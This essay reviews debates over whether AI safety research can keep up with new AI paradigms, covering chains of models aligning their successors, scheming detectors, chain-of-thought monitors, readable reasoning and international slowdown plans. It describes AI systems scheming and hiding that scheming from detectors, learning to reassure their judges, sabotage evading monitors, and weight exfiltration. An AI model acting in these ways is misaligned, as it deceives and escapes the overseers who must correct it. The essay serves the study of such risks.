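A company can raise *a* and lower *m* by moving chips and AI labour from capabilities to safety. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrusted AI safely, uses the word "tax" in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* for the extra effort needed to keep AI systems trustworthy as they improve, measured against the effort spent on capabilities. The tax could be close to zero if someone finds a method that works at every scale, or ten times the capabilities effort if nobody does. Redwood expects the tax to fall over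 time, because this work probably benefits more from extra thinking and depends less on chips than capabilities work does.

### Which research speeds up first

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that most areas of capabilities research will reach a tenfold speed-up before safety research does. It rates five areas of capabilities research and five of safety research on seven factors, such as how clear the feedback is and how much the work depends on new insights. The higher an area's overall score, the easier it should be for AI to speed up.

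| Safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Software around agents | 7.35 |
| AI control | 5.78 | Training and running efficiency | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Training data | 6.22 |
| Supervising very capable AI | 4.76 | Post-training | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pretraining algorithms | 5.37 |
| **Average** | **5.21** | **Average** | **6.45** |

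The gap exists mainly because capabilities research gets clearer feedback. It is easy to measure whether a change makes training cheaper, but hard to tell whether a theory of alignment has improved. Without the feedback factor, the averages are almost equal, at 5.94 for safety and 6.02 for capabilities. Capabilities research also has more published data to learn from and more commercial backing, and misaligned AI systems would have less reason to sabotage it. Safety research's one large advantage is that it depends less on computing power.

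Pretraining algorithms are the exception among the capabilities areas. They score lower than three of the five safety areas because testing them takes many chips. Since new architectures often need fresh pretraining, the forecast is less worrying for paradigm changes than its averages suggest. But an unfamiliar design might require a lot of alignment theory, which has the lowest score of all.

The forecast is rough. Its author spent about a week on it, combined their own ratings with those of three AI models, and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. The scores rank the areas but don't translate into values for *a* and *m*. A commenter also disputes the ratings for task length, arguing that once an AI system can do week-long tasks, measuring whether a new version is better may take a long time too. That would slow capabilities research more than the forecast assumes, while much alignment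 research can still use tasks lasting minutes or hours.

The author proposes, among other remedies, improving the feedback in safety research and letting safety researchers use each new model for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities. Better feedback would also make more research checkable, and checkable research is what Carlsmith wants to automate first.

### Each generation aligns the next

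In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, each model from Safer-2 onwards oversees a successor whose reasoning people can't read. The best argument for such a chain is that trustworthiness might grow with each generation, if the first trusted systems are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. Redwood Research calls this hope the "Basin of Good Deference".

On this view, the first systems wouldn't have to be perfect, and a reasonable target is for them to match the ability and judgement of the best human safety experts over the equivalent of decades of work. Redwood Research tentatively puts the chance of success, given a good start, above 90%, even if the developers are only about a month ahead of the dangers they must deal with. It is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but doesn't know how hard it is to reach.

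*How might we safely pass the buck to AI* includes a version with deliberately small steps. An AI system that can do three months of a top researcher's work builds one that can do six months' work, which builds one that can do a year's, and so on. Twelve doublings turn three months into 1,024 years. Each system can control its successor during short tasks but must trust it with longer ones, so "each step in the chain requires trust". If each of the twelve steps independently had a 95% chance of going well, the whole chain would have a 54% chance. At 99% per step, that would rise to 89%. The chance is higher if later systems can notice and repair earlier mistakes, as they would if the basin idea is right.

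The main objection to the chain is that a change of architecture could make a model very different in design from its predecessor, even if it is only slightly more capable. *AI 2027* contains an example. Before the story splits into its two endings, Agent-3 helps to monitor and test Agent-4, but Agent-4's vectors become as incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's are to people, even though the two models share a pretraining setup and a kind of latent reasoning. Safer-3's architecture differs more from Safer-2's than Agent-4's does from Agent-3's, so the story needs a better explanation of why Safer-2 can still read Safer-3.

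Developers also need a plan for when one system in the chain finds that its successor is scheming. They could train the successor until the alarm stops, but this may only teach it to hide its scheming. Some commenters on the proposal would use the detector only to reject models, then train new ones by different methods. Suppose 50 of 100 candidate models scheme, and a detector catches 45 of them without false alarms. Rejecting those 45 leaves 55 models, of which 5, or about 9%, scheme. Repeated rejection would also favour schemers that the detector misses, though probably more slowly than training against it would. After a change of architecture, developers would first have to establish that the detector still works.

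### People understand the change first

Others think people can't delegate this problem until they understand how AI systems will generalise beyond the current paradigm. In an online debate about how research fields progress, one participant argues that AI safety will certainly go through paradigm shifts before superintelligence. An AI assistant might produce alignment research that looks good to people but doesn't survive those shifts. Unless people know what kind of research would survive, they can't detect this flaw, and relying on the research could kill everyone.

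Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of plans to automate alignment, gives a more general version of this argument in the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*. Machine learning can often produce a system that solves a problem if people can check the solutions, but he thinks people can't reliably tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones. His example is a charitable foundation that wants an AI system to tell it when its forecasts are too relaxed. If the foundation's judges always award prizes to reassuring essays, a system trained on their verdicts will learn to reassure them.

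The proposal's defender replies that AI systems could imitate how people improve their views rather than the views themselves. Developers would check whether a system responds to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do, then let it reason for much longer than people could. This would avoid copying a particular mistake about alignment, but developers would still need examples of reasoning that they could recognise as good.

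In the online debate, another participant doubts that people need to understand each result. People might instead judge the AI system's taste and reasoning on other questions, much as they hand work to a group of experts without solving the problem themselves. This participant thinks careful use of current methods could bring the risk of handing over to a superintelligence down to perhaps 25%. The first participant replies that a safe handover requires people to recognise bad research and ensure that later generations of AI stay aligned, and that these are already the hardest parts of the alignment problem.

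Time is the main difficulty for anyone who wants people to understand the change first. If the necessary theory took 20 years and people had to do all the work themselves, a new paradigm every 7.2 months would leave them further behind with each change. A theory that covered many designs could avoid this, but people would have to find it before automated research sped up, or slow that research down.

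### Keep models readable and accept slower progress

A company could refuse designs that people can't monitor. In *AI 2027*, the readable Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, while the unreadable Agent-4 could speed it up 70-fold. If a new paradigm would take 6 years without AI speedup, one would arrive about every 3.6 months with Safer-1 and about every month with Agent-4. Three months of human checking would fit into the first gap but not the second. Refusing unreadable designs would also leave the company with fewer changes to deal with.

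Much of the lost speed might not matter. Redwood Research recommends handing over to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than necessary and as weak as possible at opaque reasoning. People will probably need months to prepare the handover, and a faster AI system can't shorten that part. For example, if a project needs three months of human work and a year of work that AI can speed up, it takes 3.6 months with AI working at 20 times human speed and just over three months at 500 times.

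The main problem is competition. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain spends October 2027 training a model that is less capable than its September model, and its Chinese rival catches up. OpenBrain regains a lead mainly because the American government effectively shuts down five competitors' projects and sells OpenBrain most of their chips, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. A company without such help might lose business to less careful rivals, and its safety work would not make their models safe.

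Models with readable reasoning might also never become capable enough. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* concludes that models relying on a written chain of thought probably won't reach the level of a superhuman coder. It bases this largely on a slowdown in METR's time horizons during 2025, when GPT-5's was a little over two hours. That evidence is now out of date. By November 2026, METR's estimates for public models had reached 27 hours, and leading models had reasoned in English at least until Astra. The analysis puts the requirement for a superhuman coder at about 800 hours, which is nearly five doublings away, or about 18 months at METR's current rate. Written reasoning may still limit progress later, but it hasn't stopped it yet.

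### Use AI labour to develop a safer paradigm

Automated researchers could also look for a new paradigm that is easier to make safe. A new design may break the assumptions behind old safety techniques, but it may also make better techniques possible. In the best case that Astral Codex Ten describes, AI researchers replace today's neural networks with a more mathematical kind of AI. People could then prove that a system is aligned, or at least that it will accept correction.

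This approach suits the strengths of AI systems better now than it would have a year ago, because they have recently produced difficult proofs that a computer can check. A proof checker gives the same answer whether or not the proof's author is trustworthy, so people could use some of the work of systems they don't fully trust. Human researchers can prepare by writing down promising but unfinished ideas. A participant in another online discussion argues that these could guide later AI systems, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about where to look.

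To prove that an AI system is "aligned" or "accepts correction", someone must first define those terms for a system acting in the real world. Even perfect checking of the proof would not catch a mistake in the definition. Writing such definitions is the kind of conceptual work that Carlsmith expects to be hardest to automate.

The new design would also have to compete with transformers trained with enormous amounts of computing power. It would need years' worth of theory and software before it could replace them, and companies would keep improving them in the meantime. Automation could shorten this work, but it could also be used to find designs that are more capable and less safe. A company or government would have to keep choosing to pursue safer designs, even when the search for more capable ones produced results sooner.

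### Slow development by agreement

An international agreement could remove much of this pressure. The Plan A scenario delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers behind it think people can't prevent superintelligence altogether but can slow it down until the world is ready.

The scenario starts with a verifiable deal between the United States and China. The two countries control the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They raise a shared limit on AI capabilities step by step, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts.

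Those systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Their connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the researchers do. Because nobody is racing, developers can keep the chain of thought readable. Astral Codex Ten expects the effort to total tens of billions of researcher-years.

This is the most direct way to satisfy the timing condition. At m = 1, a new paradigm arrives every six years on average, and people could redo two years of safety work without AI help. The plan also calls for radical openness, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that this openness would let people identify dangerous developments and stop pursuing them. For instance, governments could ban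 an architecture before anyone used it in a leading model.

The deal might fail politically before it begins. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that the plan needs political leaders to accept the safety community's view of AI and China by 2028. The reader also thinks governments might take over the AI companies, which the scenario doesn't consider. Semafor reports criticism from people who want faster development and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

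A new paradigm could also undermine a deal that was working. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. All the chips together have about 67 times the computing power of that 1.5%. If the secret project's algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient every year, the project would need about ten years to match what all the chips could do with the original algorithms. If they became three times as efficient every year, as algorithms recently have, it would need less than four. A single advance as large as the transformer in 2017, with its estimated 77-fold gain in efficiency, would be enough to match them immediately.

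That comparison probably overstates the danger, because the transformer's advantage was much smaller in small models, and a project with few chips may not find such a design. But it might not have to, if others publish one. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects human-level AI to need a new paradigm, thinks progress towards it depends mainly on people experimenting with toy models and publishing the results. Once the paradigm is known, he expects that tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence. If he is right, controlling large data centres would do little to delay the discovery. Openness about research would help inspectors notice it, but would also help anyone planning to ignore the ban.

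The plan still ends in a handover. One member of the AI Futures Project concedes that it may be very difficult to make AI systems philosophically competent enough for this, and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully. The plan also includes, as a safeguard, deals with systems that turn out to be misaligned. *Plan A by AI 2040* asks whether such systems have enough continuity for their promises to mean anything. That question is harder to answer if a model with a different architecture replaces the one that made the promise.

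### Ordinary updating is enough

Some people doubt that a special effort is necessary, because they expect AI to change gradually. In the debate about research fields, one participant points out that developers can improve data, attention, optimizers and chip code almost independently. Even a large change, such as replacing attention with another mechanism, can leave most of the other parts in place. Safety researchers could then update their tools one at a time, as they already do. Barak's prediction of frequent releases that differ only slightly supports this view, as does the fact that research agents have so far mostly produced incremental gains.

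A mechanical engineer in the same debate offers a counterexample from surgical robots. When engineers build a new kind of robot, the hardest part is often working out the requirements, such as which tools the robot must hold and how far it must move. If the requirements are wrong, improving each part won't make the design right. The equivalent mistake in alignment would be to keep improving a monitor after the dangerous reasoning had moved somewhere the monitor couldn't detect it.

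Gradual change can also weaken safety measures a little at a time. Suppose a chain-of-thought monitor catches 90% of sabotage attempts, and each new model lowers that rate by 5% of its current value. The first release would reduce it to 85.5%, which a company might accept. After 14 releases, it would be about 44%. Ordinary updating would work only if someone measured the total decline and was willing to stop a release because of it.

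The view that AI will change gradually is more convincing for architectures than for safety techniques, because a change as small as latent reasoning can make a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning ineffective.

### The disputed premises

| Premise | Who relies on it | Who doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| A change of design will break important safety techniques before or during the handover | Those who want to keep models readable | Those who think ordinary updating is enough |
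| An AI system can judge a design that people don't understand | Those who would have each generation align the next | Those who want people to understand the change first |
| Someone can hold back a more capable design for long enough | Those who favour readable models, a safer paradigm or an international agreement | Those who expect companies to hand over in a rush |
| Safety research can speed up nearly as much as the search for new designs | Those who would have each generation align the next | Those who expect poor feedback to hold safety research back |

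People can hold more than one of these positions. Redwood Research would much prefer to buy more time, but thinks handing over to AI systems is probably the best option if nobody can. The AI Futures Project member who worries about philosophical competence also thinks people should mostly be handing the work over by the end of Plan A. They disagree with Yudkowsky about whether people can know that an AI system can be trusted with the work before solving the alignment problem themselves.
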